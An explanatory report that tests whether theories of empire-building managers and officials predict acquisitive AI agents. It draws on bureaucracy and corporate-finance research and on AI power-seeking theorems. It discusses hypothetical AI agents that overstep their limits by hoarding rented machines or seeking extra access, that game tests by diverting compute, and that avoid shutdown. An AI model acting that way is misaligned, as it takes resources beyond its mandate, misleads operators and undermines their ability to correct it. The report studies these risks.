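# Empire-Building Managers and Trained AI Agents: Where the Analogy Fails

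## The inference from managers to AI agents

In the economics of organisations, empire-building means enlarging the staff, budget or firm one controls beyond what serves the principal, the people one works for. A chief executive's principal is the shareholders, and a public agency head's is a minister or legislature. Most managers and officials hold a bounded mandate, which is a task or office with limits on its goal, duration or resources. The best-known theories of why they overstep it are William Niskanen's, on public bureaus, and Michael Jensen's, on company managers.

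Companies now give bounded tasks to AI agents as well. Such an agent is usually a language model with tools: it can run programs, search files and send requests to other computers, and it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Some writers expect these agents to gather more than their tasks need, as managers sometimes do. Set out in steps, the inference is:

1. Managers and officials have bounded mandates.
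2. Many of them still expand what they control beyond what their principals need.
3. AI agents will have bounded mandates too.
4. So AI agents will also become acquisitive, gaining or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what their tasks need.

Suppose the head of a city's records department has eight staff and two years to digitise the land register. Eight people could finish on time, but she asks for four more and gets them. When the register is complete, she turns the team into a training unit that nobody requested and keeps all twelve posts. Now suppose a firm gives a coding agent 100 hours of rented computing time to speed up a slow program. The agent finishes after 60, but it keeps the rented machines reserved in case later work needs them and applies for access to a second group of machines. Both are acquisitive. An agent that spent all 100 hours on the program, or asked for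 50 more and gave a true reason, would not be, and neither would a department head who needed twelve people.

The four steps leave a gap, because a bounded mandate fails to prevent empire-building but does not cause it. Something else moves the department head past her limits, perhaps her pay, her rank or her hopes for the next post. A coding agent's bounded mandate is therefore little reason to expect expansion, unless something about the agent pushes it the same way. The human cases do support a more modest claim, that writing a limit into a job does not by itself make the holder keep to it. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will stay small simply because their tasks are small.

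### The comparison in use

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) lists organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as patterns that expand their own influence. Christiano says such patterns can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. The bureaucrats only illustrate the class, and his case for AI rests on a separate argument about training. Machine learning searches over many policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking policy would score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

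Christiano says he does not know how often training would find such a policy. He worries because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. However, training modifies successful policies gradually, so a model might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He doubts that this protection lasts, because in a capable system with an imperfect grasp of its goal, a little more influence-seeking could improve the score as much as a little more understanding. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even after a serious effort to prevent it. None of this reasoning depends on how bureaucrats behave.

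Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, drew the comparison as a table in 2025. Its columns cover a corporation with a humanitarian mission, a person who claims altruistic goals, and a future general AI. The rows separate each one's stated goals from the goals that fit its behaviour. The corporation often rules out options that plainly conflict with its mission, then picks whichever of the rest brings the most profit, power or brand value. The person often does the same with happiness, status, wealth or power. Kokotajlo put question marks in the AI's cell for behavioural goals and offered only guesses elsewhere. He uses the human cases to raise questions about the AI, without assuming that the answers will be the same.

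*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) also proposes applying economists' models of human employment to groups of language-model agents in which a supervisor hands out subtasks. Its example is a gold miner whose effort the employer cannot see. On a flat wage, the miner shirks. A $100 bonus for a good find makes effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner values money and dislikes effort. The paper argues that language models can develop goals that conflict with their assigned ones. If so, the problem of hidden action would be real for them too, but it would not follow that they have anything like the miner's interest in pay.

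Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, comes closer to the coding agent. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a firm that hands computing capacity $A$ to an AI agent, which diverts an amount $b$ to an unauthorised task. The agent chooses $b$ to maximise

$$J = m\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, $m$ is the share of it that people can expect to keep given the risk of an economy-wide loss, and $f(b)$ is a score the owner does not value, such as credit for passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent diverts capacity until diverting one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it raises the score. The score is a private benefit because the agent gains from it and the owner does not. Pinter assumes this benefit without explaining where it comes from, though studies of AI models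 that game their tests give the assumption some support. Because $A$ is fixed once the owner has installed it, the agent can misuse its budget but not enlarge it, so even if the model is right, it describes something short of empire-building.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI but notes two differences. An artificial agent can depart from its principal's aims without any psychological self-interest, and it is not fixed at the moment of delegation. Both differences depend on how developers make and run these systems.

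### How developers make and run an agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge amount of mostly human text. The model predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", during this stage. He heads the AI company Anthropic, so he has seen much of this kind of training, but he also has a stake in how people see its results.

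Developers then train the model by reward. In one episode the model receives a task, say a program with a failing test, and takes a series of steps: it opens files, changes code, runs the test again. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the attempt. If the episode has $T$ steps and step $t$ earns reward $r_t$, the total that counts is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

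In the simplest set-up, nothing after step $T$ counts toward the sum. The algorithm changes the weights in small steps to make behaviour that scored well more likely, a process this report calls gradient-based shaping. The environment then normally resets, so the model loses any machines or passwords it collected, and only the change in the weights remains. A habit of collecting can therefore outlast the episode in which it raised the score.

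To deploy a model, the developer loads copies of its finished weights onto many computers. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. The weights usually stay fixed while an instance works, and its record disappears at the end unless someone saves it. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, working separately or together. "The agent" can therefore mean the weights, one instance or a whole group. This ambiguity is already awkward for lawyers, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats establishing which AI did what as a problem to solve in order to hold anyone accountable.

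### Power as a means and power for its own sake

Power-seeking is instrumental when an agent seeks resources or influence because they help with a further goal, and intrinsic when it seeks them even where they serve no further goal. A coding agent seeks power instrumentally if it rents a second machine because its tests would miss the deadline on one. If the first machine were faster, it would have no reason to rent another. An agent that seeks power intrinsically reserves a second machine even for a job that takes a minute, and does so again on the next job. Managers can differ in the same way: one official seeks a bigger budget to house more homeless families, while another simply likes running a big department.

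Most writing on AI has dealt with the instrumental kind, treating power as a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the background to work by Omohundro and Bostrom, though neither gave power itself much explicit attention, and credits many later researchers with adding it to the list of such goals. Amodei describes a version of the argument that covers both kinds. In this version, a model is trained on many varied tasks that gaining power helps with, and so develops either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power as a means. He criticises the argument for treating a vague claim about incentives as proof. In particular, he thinks it wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly. He still thinks power-seeking is possible,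 and suggests that it could also come from a persona picked up in pretraining.

The two kinds can be hard to separate. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) argues that training might produce the intrinsic kind. The writer gwern replies that there is no real difference, because buying a little spare computing time is like buying insurance, and an agent that never did it would be bad at its job. That seems right for small reserves, since nobody knows exactly how much a task will need. The distinction matters more once the need has clearly gone. If the firm tells the coding agent that the job is over and no more work is coming, an agent that kept the machines only for that job no longer has a reason to hold them. One that still holds them is either serving some other goal or has acquired a habit of holding them, and the firm would have to look for different causes and remedies in each case.

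### Which differences count

The inference from managers to AI agents is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have criteria for judging such arguments. In the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here, managers are the source, trained agents are the target, and empire-building is the further feature.

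Counting similarities and differences is a poor test of an analogy, because some of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, and "is congruent with", among line segments, share the same formal properties. Swans of one colour flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do. Differences can be irrelevant too, as a coding agent's lack of a surname is to whether it will hoard computing time.

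In 1966, Mary Hesse required a good analogy to have causal relations among the relevant features of the source. She rejected an analogy once the target was shown to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. By her standard, this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Her standard is difficult to apply because what is essential depends on what one is trying to infer. In his later account, Paul Bartha therefore begins by spelling out the connection that produces the further feature in the source. He then asks whether the target is known to lack something on which that connection depends, and he calls such a lack a critical disanalogy.

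A difference between managers and AI agents matters to the inference only if it involves a cause of empire-building. It weakens the inference if a cause present in managers is missing in AI agents, and strengthens it if a cause is stronger in AI agents than in managers or if AI agents have an additional one.

A difference between two things can strengthen an analogy between them, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely. By the same reasoning, an agent that lacked something that restrains managers would be more likely to expand than they are, even if it resembled them very little in other ways.

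The test can show whether the inference is sound, but not whether its conclusion is true. An analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, and even if this one fails, AI agents might still become acquisitive through causes that no manager shares. Some differences can also go either way, depending on how long developers make an episode and what operators let an instance save. Each difference below involves a known or suspected cause of empire-building.

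| Cause at issue | Manager or official | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time over which gains count | A career of decades | An episode, after which the count of reward restarts |
| How habits form | Experience and promotion over years | Gradient-based shaping over a great many episodes |
| Pay and status | Salary and rank, which may rise with the size of the department | No salary; a score for the task |
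| Inherited motives | Evolved drives | Patterns learned from human text in pretraining |
| Lasting identity | One person, with a reputation that carries over between posts | Weights that persist, and instances that usually end with the task |
| Who keeps the gains | The manager, in part | The operator, other instances or nobody, depending on the set-up |
| Number of actors | Usually one person in each post | Many instances with the same weights |

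## How far managers and officials do build empires

The second step of the inference is that many managers and officials expand what they control beyond what their principals need. Niskanen and Jensen gave reasons to expect this, but much of what other researchers have since found in salary records, investment figures and factory openings is evidence against it.

### Niskanen's budget-maximising official

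Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what the head of a government bureau might want: salary, perquisites of office, public reputation, power, patronage, and ease in managing and changing the bureau. He claimed that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so an official who wants any mixture of them will act as if she wanted the largest budget she could get.

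Niskanen asserted that a bigger budget benefits the head of a bureau. He did not defend each benefit separately, but plausible reasons exist. A large bureau has more senior grades, so its top post tends to pay better, and it can absorb the cost of a car or a good office. Its head makes decisions that affect more people, which brings power and public notice. A bigger budget also gives the head more jobs and contracts to hand out as patronage. Managing is easier while the budget grows, because the head can start something new without taking posts away from anybody.

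Officials need not be selfish to behave this way. Niskanen thought the budget was a good stand-in even for the aims of an official who cared little about money and mostly wanted to make changes in the public interest. Such an official seeks power as a means to those changes, but her bureau still grows.

Wanting a larger budget does not produce one, since the legislature has to grant it. Niskanen's explanation is that a bureau does not sell its output by the unit, as a shop does. It offers a whole programme in exchange for a whole budget, and the legislature can take the offer or go without. Suppose the legislature values $Q$ units of some service at

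$$V(Q) = 100Q - Q^2,$$

and each unit costs 60 to produce. One more unit is worth about $100 - 2Q$, which falls as output grows and equals the cost when $Q = 20$. At that point the service is worth 1,600 and costs 1,200, so the legislature comes out 400 ahead. This is the efficient output. A bureau that wants the largest budget will instead offer the largest programme whose value still covers its cost:

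$$100Q - Q^2 = 60Q, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = 40.$$

The budget is now 2,400 instead of 1,200, and the legislature no longer gains anything. An auditor would find no waste, because the bureau produces its 40 units as cheaply as anyone could, but the last 20 units cost more than they are worth.

The legislature accepts because it does not know what a smaller programme would cost. The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, describes how the bureau exploits this by exaggerating the cost of every smaller programme until none looks worth buying. In this example, it would have to claim that 20 units cost more than 1,600. A legislature that knew the true cost was 60 a unit could order 20 instead.

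If costs are low enough, the bureau also ends up with money to spare. If each unit costs 40, it would stop at 50 units, because the legislature places no value on any more. Its budget would be 2,500, but the necessary cost would be only 2,000. Niskanen didn't expect such a bureau to help find the other 500, because it has no incentive to reveal its lowest possible cost or even to work it out. Under his assumptions, a bureau produces up to twice as much as a competitive industry would.

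Friedman thinks the model is mistaken at a basic level, because officials should care about the money they can divert to their own purposes, not their total budget. He imagines two officials, Abe and Bernie. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and the office rent. Most people would rather be Bernie, who has a budget of $1 million and no duties.

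Friedman's correction substantially changes the result of the worked example. An official who wants the largest surplus over cost maximises $(100Q - Q^2) - 60Q$, which is greatest at $Q = 20$. She produces the efficient amount and charges 1,600 for it.

| What the official wants | Output | Necessary cost | Budget | Left over for the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the legislature wants | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
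| The largest budget (Niskanen) | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| The largest surplus (Friedman) | 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 |

The 400 is an agency rent, the extra gain an agent can extract because its principal cannot see everything. Both officials have the same secret and bargaining position, but one runs a bureau twice the proper size and the other runs a comfortable one of the right size. Friedman's example may be a little unfair to Niskanen, since Abe gets to choose who supplies $9.9 million of paper, and an official who values patronage would value that choice. The model's prediction therefore depends on what officials want, which Niskanen assumed and did not measure.

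### Jensen's managers with spare cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that company managers have reasons to grow their firms beyond the optimal size. Growth gives them power by putting more resources under their control. It also tends to raise their pay, which earlier research had linked to sales growth. Many firms also reward middle managers with promotions instead of bonuses, which adds pressure to grow because promotions require new posts.

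Managers can act on these wishes when the firm has free cash flow. Jensen defined this as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value (one expected to earn more than investors could get elsewhere at similar risk). Shareholders would be better off receiving that cash. But managers who pay it out have less to control, and they may later have to ask investors for new capital and answer their questions. Jensen worried that managers would instead keep the money and spend it on poor projects.

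He saw debt as one remedy. Managers can promise higher dividends and cut them later, but a firm that misses its debt payments can end up in bankruptcy court. Borrowing heavily and handing the proceeds to shareholders therefore commits future cash to lenders before managers can spend it.

Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and consumption then fell. The industry had too much capacity and a lot of cash. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for the top 200 firms in one business survey. The oil companies kept exploring, though estimates of their returns ranged from under 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought companies in other lines of business. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon acquired Vydec, which made office equipment. Jensen counted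 these purchases among the least successful of the decade.

The oil industry case fits Jensen's theory well, but bad returns do not prove that managers wanted power. They may have misjudged the price of oil, and Jensen attributed the failed purchases partly to bad luck and inexperience outside the industry. Share prices are stronger evidence. When oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, their shares fell, so investors already thought the spending was excessive. But Jensen also reported that shares in industrial firms generally rose when they announced more investment. Investors apparently saw overspending as a problem in the oil industry, not in companies generally.

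### Pay, growth and investment

Salary is the first item on Niskanen's list and the easiest to check. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, used a random sample of white-collar US federal workers to estimate how an agency's growth affected its staff's pay. They found no significant positive relationship.

Civil service rules explain why. *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, a later study by Johnson and Libecap (1994), describes a system in which pay and promotion follow time on the job, a national pay plan sets salaries, and most raises are across-the-board percentage increases. Officials therefore get much the same raise whether their agency doubles or shrinks. Career officials also have tenure, so they have less to fear from cuts.

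This is good evidence against the salary motive in one civil service, but it does not rule out other motives. A bureau head on a fixed salary may still enjoy power or a public reputation. A random sample of white-collar staff also contains few bureau heads, who are the people Niskanen had in mind. Still, writers on bureaucracy had often asserted that officials promote growth to raise their salaries, and the study found no such link in its sample.

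Johnson and Libecap do not conclude that federal officials are under firm control. The president and Congress both have authority over the bureaucracy, and when they send conflicting signals, officials may gain room to do as they prefer. Researchers disagree about how much room. One study of the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, linked the agency's controversial decisions in the 1970s to the make-up and demands of the congressional subcommittees that oversaw it, which suggests that Congress had more control than Niskanen supposed. Johnson and Libecap reply that Congress's power to stop a runaway agency does not show that agencies never act independently.

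For companies, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, devised a test that could come out either way. Investing might give a manager a private benefit, because she likes running a bigger firm, or a private cost, because every new plant is more work to oversee. In their model, the manager chooses a level of investment

$$I = m + \frac{B}{\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the level of investment that is best for shareholders, $\alpha$ is the manager's share of any change in the firm's value, and $B$ is the manager's private benefit from each unit invested. Managers invest too much if they enjoy investing ($B > 0$) and too little if they find it a burden ($B < 0$).

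Suppose the best level of investment is 100 and the manager's share is 5 per cent. With $B = 1$, she invests 120; with $B = -1$, she invests 80. If her share rises to 10 per cent, the empire-builder cuts back to 110 and the shirker goes up to 90. Profit improves in both cases, so a finding that stronger incentives go with better performance fits either kind of manager. Whether investment rises or falls shows which kind a firm has, at least when firms differ mainly in how risky they are or how much risk their managers will bear. If they differ mainly in $B$, the pattern changes, because shareholders give the strongest incentives to the managers most inclined to overinvest or underinvest. But in all these cases, investment and performance move in the same direction only if managers find investing burdensome.

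Aggarwal and Samwick applied the test to 5,665 yearly observations of 1,494 large and medium-sized American firms between 1993 and 1997. They measured incentives by the share of any change in the firm's value that went to its top five executives through stock and options. The median share was 2.9 per cent. They measured performance by Tobin's Q, the firm's market value relative to the book value of its assets. Both investment and performance rose with incentives. In their simplest comparison within firms over time, each extra percentage point of incentives was associated with a Q about 0.012 higher (the average was 2.0) and an investment rate about 0.23 percentage points higher (the average was 24 per cent). They concluded that managers on the whole invest too little, and found no support for overinvestment driven by private benefits.

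The effects are small, and the conclusion relies on the model's account of why incentives differ between firms. Aggarwal and Samwick consider a rival explanation, in which managers cut investment to pay dividends that make the firm look healthy, but doubt it because dividends had no clear relationship with either outcome. A more serious problem is that they counted only spending on property, plant and equipment. This measure would miss the oil companies' purchases of retailers and office-equipment makers, and buying other companies is an obvious way to build an empire. Some evidence also supports Jensen. A study they cite of 76 firms bought out by their own managers found that profitability rose and capital spending fell after the purchase. The average manager may well be a shirker while some firms are run by real empire-builders.

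### Managers who prefer a quiet life

Neither test shows directly what managers do when somebody stops watching them. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) examines this using laws that many American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. Managers often lose their jobs after a hostile takeover, which is a purchase of their company that they oppose, so the threat of one gives them a reason to run the company well. The laws in the study blocked a buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed beforehand.

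These laws covered every firm incorporated in the state, wherever its factories were. Researchers could therefore compare a New York plant owned by a company incorporated in Delaware with a New York plant owned by a company incorporated in California. Delaware's 1988 law shielded only the first company's managers, but both plants faced the same local economy. Any later difference between the plants was probably due to the law.

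Firms shielded from takeovers showed no significant change in size or capital spending, although they should have grown if their managers wanted to build empires. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent, while productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan interpret this as evidence that managers preferred a quiet life. They avoided the unpleasantness of closing plants and the effort of opening them, and perhaps raised pay to avoid conflict with their staff.

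The managers were therefore serving their shareholders worse without building anything. Part of this behaviour counts as acquisitive, since the firms kept old plants they should have closed, much as the department head kept her twelve posts. But keeping what one has is much easier than expanding, and evidence that managers do it doesn't show that they also try to expand.

Finance and legal scholars have since questioned research that relies on these laws. Firms often already had other takeover defences, so the protection a new law added varied from firm to firm, and many studies did not account for this. The criticism weakens confidence in the exact figures, but it does not make the result evidence of empire-building, because even weak protection should have led to a little growth if managers had wanted it.

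### Officials who would rather shape a bureau than enlarge it

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, set out to refute the economic approach to bureaucracy but ended up producing his own version of it, the bureau-shaping model, which gives a different account of what officials want. He still assumed that officials pursue their own interests and that governments depend on them for information about costs, but he no longer treated a bureau as one person with one set of wishes.

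Dunleavy's first reason is that a larger budget is a collective good inside the bureau. An official who spends months fighting for it shares the benefit with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom did nothing to win it. She would often do better to spend the time on her own promotion or on getting more interesting work. Second, he thinks the most senior officials, who have the most influence over policy, would rather work in a small, elite agency close to the centre of power than run a huge one with many staff and many things that can go wrong.

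Such officials would keep policy advice for themselves and give routine work away. They would favour moving service delivery to separate agencies, as Britain did in its Next Steps programme, or handing it to contractors. In health and social work, they would favour closing large institutions and caring for people in the community. These reforms fit the model, but they are weak evidence of what officials preferred, because ministers also had their own reasons to want them.

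An official who behaved like this would not be an empire-builder, though she might gain influence while her bureau shrank. Anyone who looked for acquisitive behaviour only in headcounts and spending would miss her. They would also miss an AI agent that used little computing time but collected permissions.

### What the agency literature implies for AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses research on principals and agents to argue against Christiano's fear of influence-seeking AI. Hanson accepts that AI agents may extract some agency rents, as human agents do. He expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the work: if people delegate twice as much and get twice the value, they lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and are still better off. He reads Christiano as fearing that losses will grow so fast that more capable AI leaves people worse off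 than before.

Hanson says he knows of no support, in a very large economics literature, for the claim that smarter agents make delegation worse when other things are equal. Economists have found many other things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Most of their models assume agents who reason perfectly, and these models typically predict modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must choose people to manage the estate. He says it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing abler people.

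His critics answer that the models are too brittle to support his conclusion. Each describes a particular job under particular rules, and a small change in the assumptions can change the result, so modest rents in the cases economists have studied are weak evidence about a new case. Both the agents and the principals in these models are very clever. The critics searched the literature and asked specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The second assumption rules out an AI doing something nobody thought of, so these models can't reassure someone who fears that.

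They add that a rent measures only what the agent takes, not what it does afterwards. If a guard saves his overpayment, buys a gun with it and shoots his employer, the rent is still only the overpayment. Christiano thinks ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario, if AI systems kept them and used them to gain influence over many years.

Hanson finds this objection too easy, because one can say of any theory that its assumptions are imperfect and that some untested combination of them might give a different answer. Real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, and if this caused large failures that the models missed, economists would have had good reason to study it. He thinks those who say AI is different should have to argue for it.

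Hanson has a point about intelligence, since nothing in this literature shows that ability alone makes an agent acquisitive. But modest rents are weaker evidence against empire-building than they look. In Aggarwal and Samwick's model, shareholders adjust the manager's basic salary until she is no better off than she would be in another job. A manager who enjoys running a large firm accepts lower pay and so earns no rent, but she still invests 120 where 100 would be best. A principal who checked only how much the agent gained would therefore miss the overexpansion.

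### When managers expand

The oil companies of the early 1980s combined several conditions that the other cases had only in part. By Jensen's account, their managers gained power and probably pay from growth. They had far more cash than good projects, and they could spend it without justifying their plans to investors. Expansion is less likely when any of these conditions is missing. Federal officials may have wide discretion, but their salaries do not depend on the size of their agencies. Managers of a heavily indebted firm might want to expand it but lack the money.

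Weak scrutiny lets managers do what they prefer, which isn't always to expand. In the firms that anti-takeover laws protected, managers seem to have preferred to make fewer difficult decisions. To build an empire, managers must also want a larger organization, either because their pay or standing rises with its size or because they like being in control.

The second step of the inference therefore holds mainly when managers and officials gain pay or standing from running a larger organization, have spare resources, and face little scrutiny over how they use them. The firm that gives a coding agent 100 hours of computing time controls the last two conditions, because it sets the allowance and decides how carefully to check the logs. The first depends on whether anything in the agent's training made holding more resources worthwhile.

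## Career length against episode length

Extra resources are worth gathering only if there is time left to use them. A manager who wins a larger department at 45 may have 20 years of better pay ahead of her, whereas a coding agent is normally rewarded only for what happens within its episode. If managers build empires partly because their careers are long, their behavior is weaker evidence that AI agents trained on short episodes will do the same.

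### Chief executives near retirement

Yim's *The acquisitiveness of youth* (2013) found that chief executives tend to get a large, permanent pay rise when their company buys another. Ignoring interest, a permanent rise of $1 million a year is worth $20 million to a chief executive with 20 years left in the job and $2 million to one with two years left. Younger chief executives therefore have more to gain from an acquisition, and a firm whose chief executive is 20 years older is about 30 per cent less likely to announce one.

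Age affects more than how long an executive has left to work. Young executives might be overconfident, or firms that plan to buy others might prefer to hire them, but Yim finds that neither explains the pattern. If older executives simply had less energy for big projects, they should cut back on every kind of investment, but Yim finds no age effect for investments that bring no permanent pay rise.

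The study still cannot show how much of this is empire-building. The 30 per cent difference between the two groups could mean that young executives buy too many companies or that older ones buy too few. The study also does not separate the effect of a long career from the effect of a permanent reward. If the extra pay had lasted only a year, a long career would have added little to the temptation to buy.

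Jenter and Lewellen (2011), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, studied the chief executives of target firms, who often lose their remaining years in the job because a merger forces them to retire early. A firm's chance of receiving a takeover bid is close to 4 per cent a year while its chief executive is under 65 and rises to 6 per cent once she reaches that age. Buyers also pay smaller premiums for firms whose chief executives are over 65, which suggests that these executives resist less.

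These executives are giving up a firm, so the result bears on empire-building only indirectly. It suggests that people cling less to control when they have little time left to enjoy it. Remaining time may not be the whole explanation, because bids jump at 65 with no gradual rise beforehand, even though a chief executive of 64 has almost as little to lose. Executives may be planning around a customary retirement date, and an AI agent has no such custom unless somebody gives it one.

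### When it pays to grow first

A simple model shows why the time left matters. Suppose an agent starts with a capacity of 1 and works for $n$ steps. In each step it can either raise its capacity by 10 per cent or produce output equal to its capacity. Growth helps most when it comes early, so the best plan is to grow for the first $k$ steps and produce for the rest. Total output is then

$$Y = 1.1^k\,(n-k).$$

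One more step of growth multiplies capacity by 1.1 but leaves one step fewer for production. It raises output if

$$1.1\,(n-k-1) > n-k, \quad \text{which means} \quad n-k > 11.$$

The agent should therefore keep growing while more than 11 steps remain. With exactly 11 left, growing and producing are equally good.

| Steps available | Steps spent on growth | Total output | Output without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
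| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 or 10 | 25.9 | 20 |
| 40 | 29 or 30 | 174.5 | 40 |

An agent with 10 steps has no reason to gather anything, while one with 40 should spend about three quarters of its time gathering. Gathering is worthwhile only in episodes longer than $1 + 1/g$ steps, where $g$ is the rate at which capacity grows per step of gathering. This cut-off is 3 steps if capacity grows by 50 per cent per step and 101 steps if it grows by 1 per cent.

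Clock time does not appear in the model. A department head who can expand once a year gets 20 rounds of growth in 20 years. A coding agent that can rent more machines every three minutes gets 20 rounds in an hour, and if each round adds 10 per cent to its capacity, its best plan is the same as hers. An episode counts as short only if it ends before resources can compound. If the firm fixes the agent's allowance at 100 hours and grants no extensions, the agent gets no rounds of growth, however long the job takes.

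The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are too short to encourage gathering power on a large scale. He gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but there might not be time. He also names some tasks that are long enough, such as helping a company grow over the next five years.

So far the agent has maximized output, but a fixed target limits how much growth is useful. With 40 steps, the agent can produce 40 units without growing. To produce 60 it needs 6 steps of growth, and to produce 100 it needs 15. Growing more than that doesn't help it meet the target, except perhaps by providing a small reserve.

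A target limits growth less if the agent also gains by finishing early. The quickest way to produce 40 units takes 25 steps, at least 12 of which go to growth. A firm that scores its coding agent on speed therefore gives it a reason to acquire more machines than it needs to meet the deadline. As long as the faster result is worth the extra machines to the firm, the agent is doing its job well, and it becomes acquisitive when it keeps growing past that point.

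### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The compounding model assumes one kind of task. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved more general results about an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the future.

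Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ by how well the agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In this sense, a powerful state is a good starting point for many different tasks.

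If the paths open from one state include a copy of all the paths open from another, with the states renamed, then one theorem shows that the first state has at least as much power as the second under most reward functions. Another theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of paths tends to be optimal. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so most reward functions in these models favour avoiding shutdown.

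Suppose a left door leads to room A, and a right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can enter room B or room C. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. Room A gets the 3 in two of them, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up should take the right door in the other four. An agent that counts only the reward from its next step would compare room A with the corridor and ignore rooms B and C.

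The role of $\gamma$ therefore differs between results. The two theorems above hold for any $\gamma$ below 1. The result that the doors illustrate, that an agent should head for larger sets of final states, applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues offer the claim nearest to empire-building, that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others, only as a conjecture for $\gamma$ close to 1.

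The compounding model gives a rough threshold. If the agent has no fixed deadline but discounts the future, growing before producing is worthwhile only when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. This is equivalent to the earlier cut-off, because an agent with a 1 in 11 chance of stopping after each step works for 11 steps on average.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that these results do not support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. He first objects that they mostly concern avoiding shutdown, and that keeping one's options open falls far short of taking everybody's resources. He adds that an agent's other goals may hold it back. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

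Thorstad's next objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. One reply is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the option counting that the original conclusion relied on.

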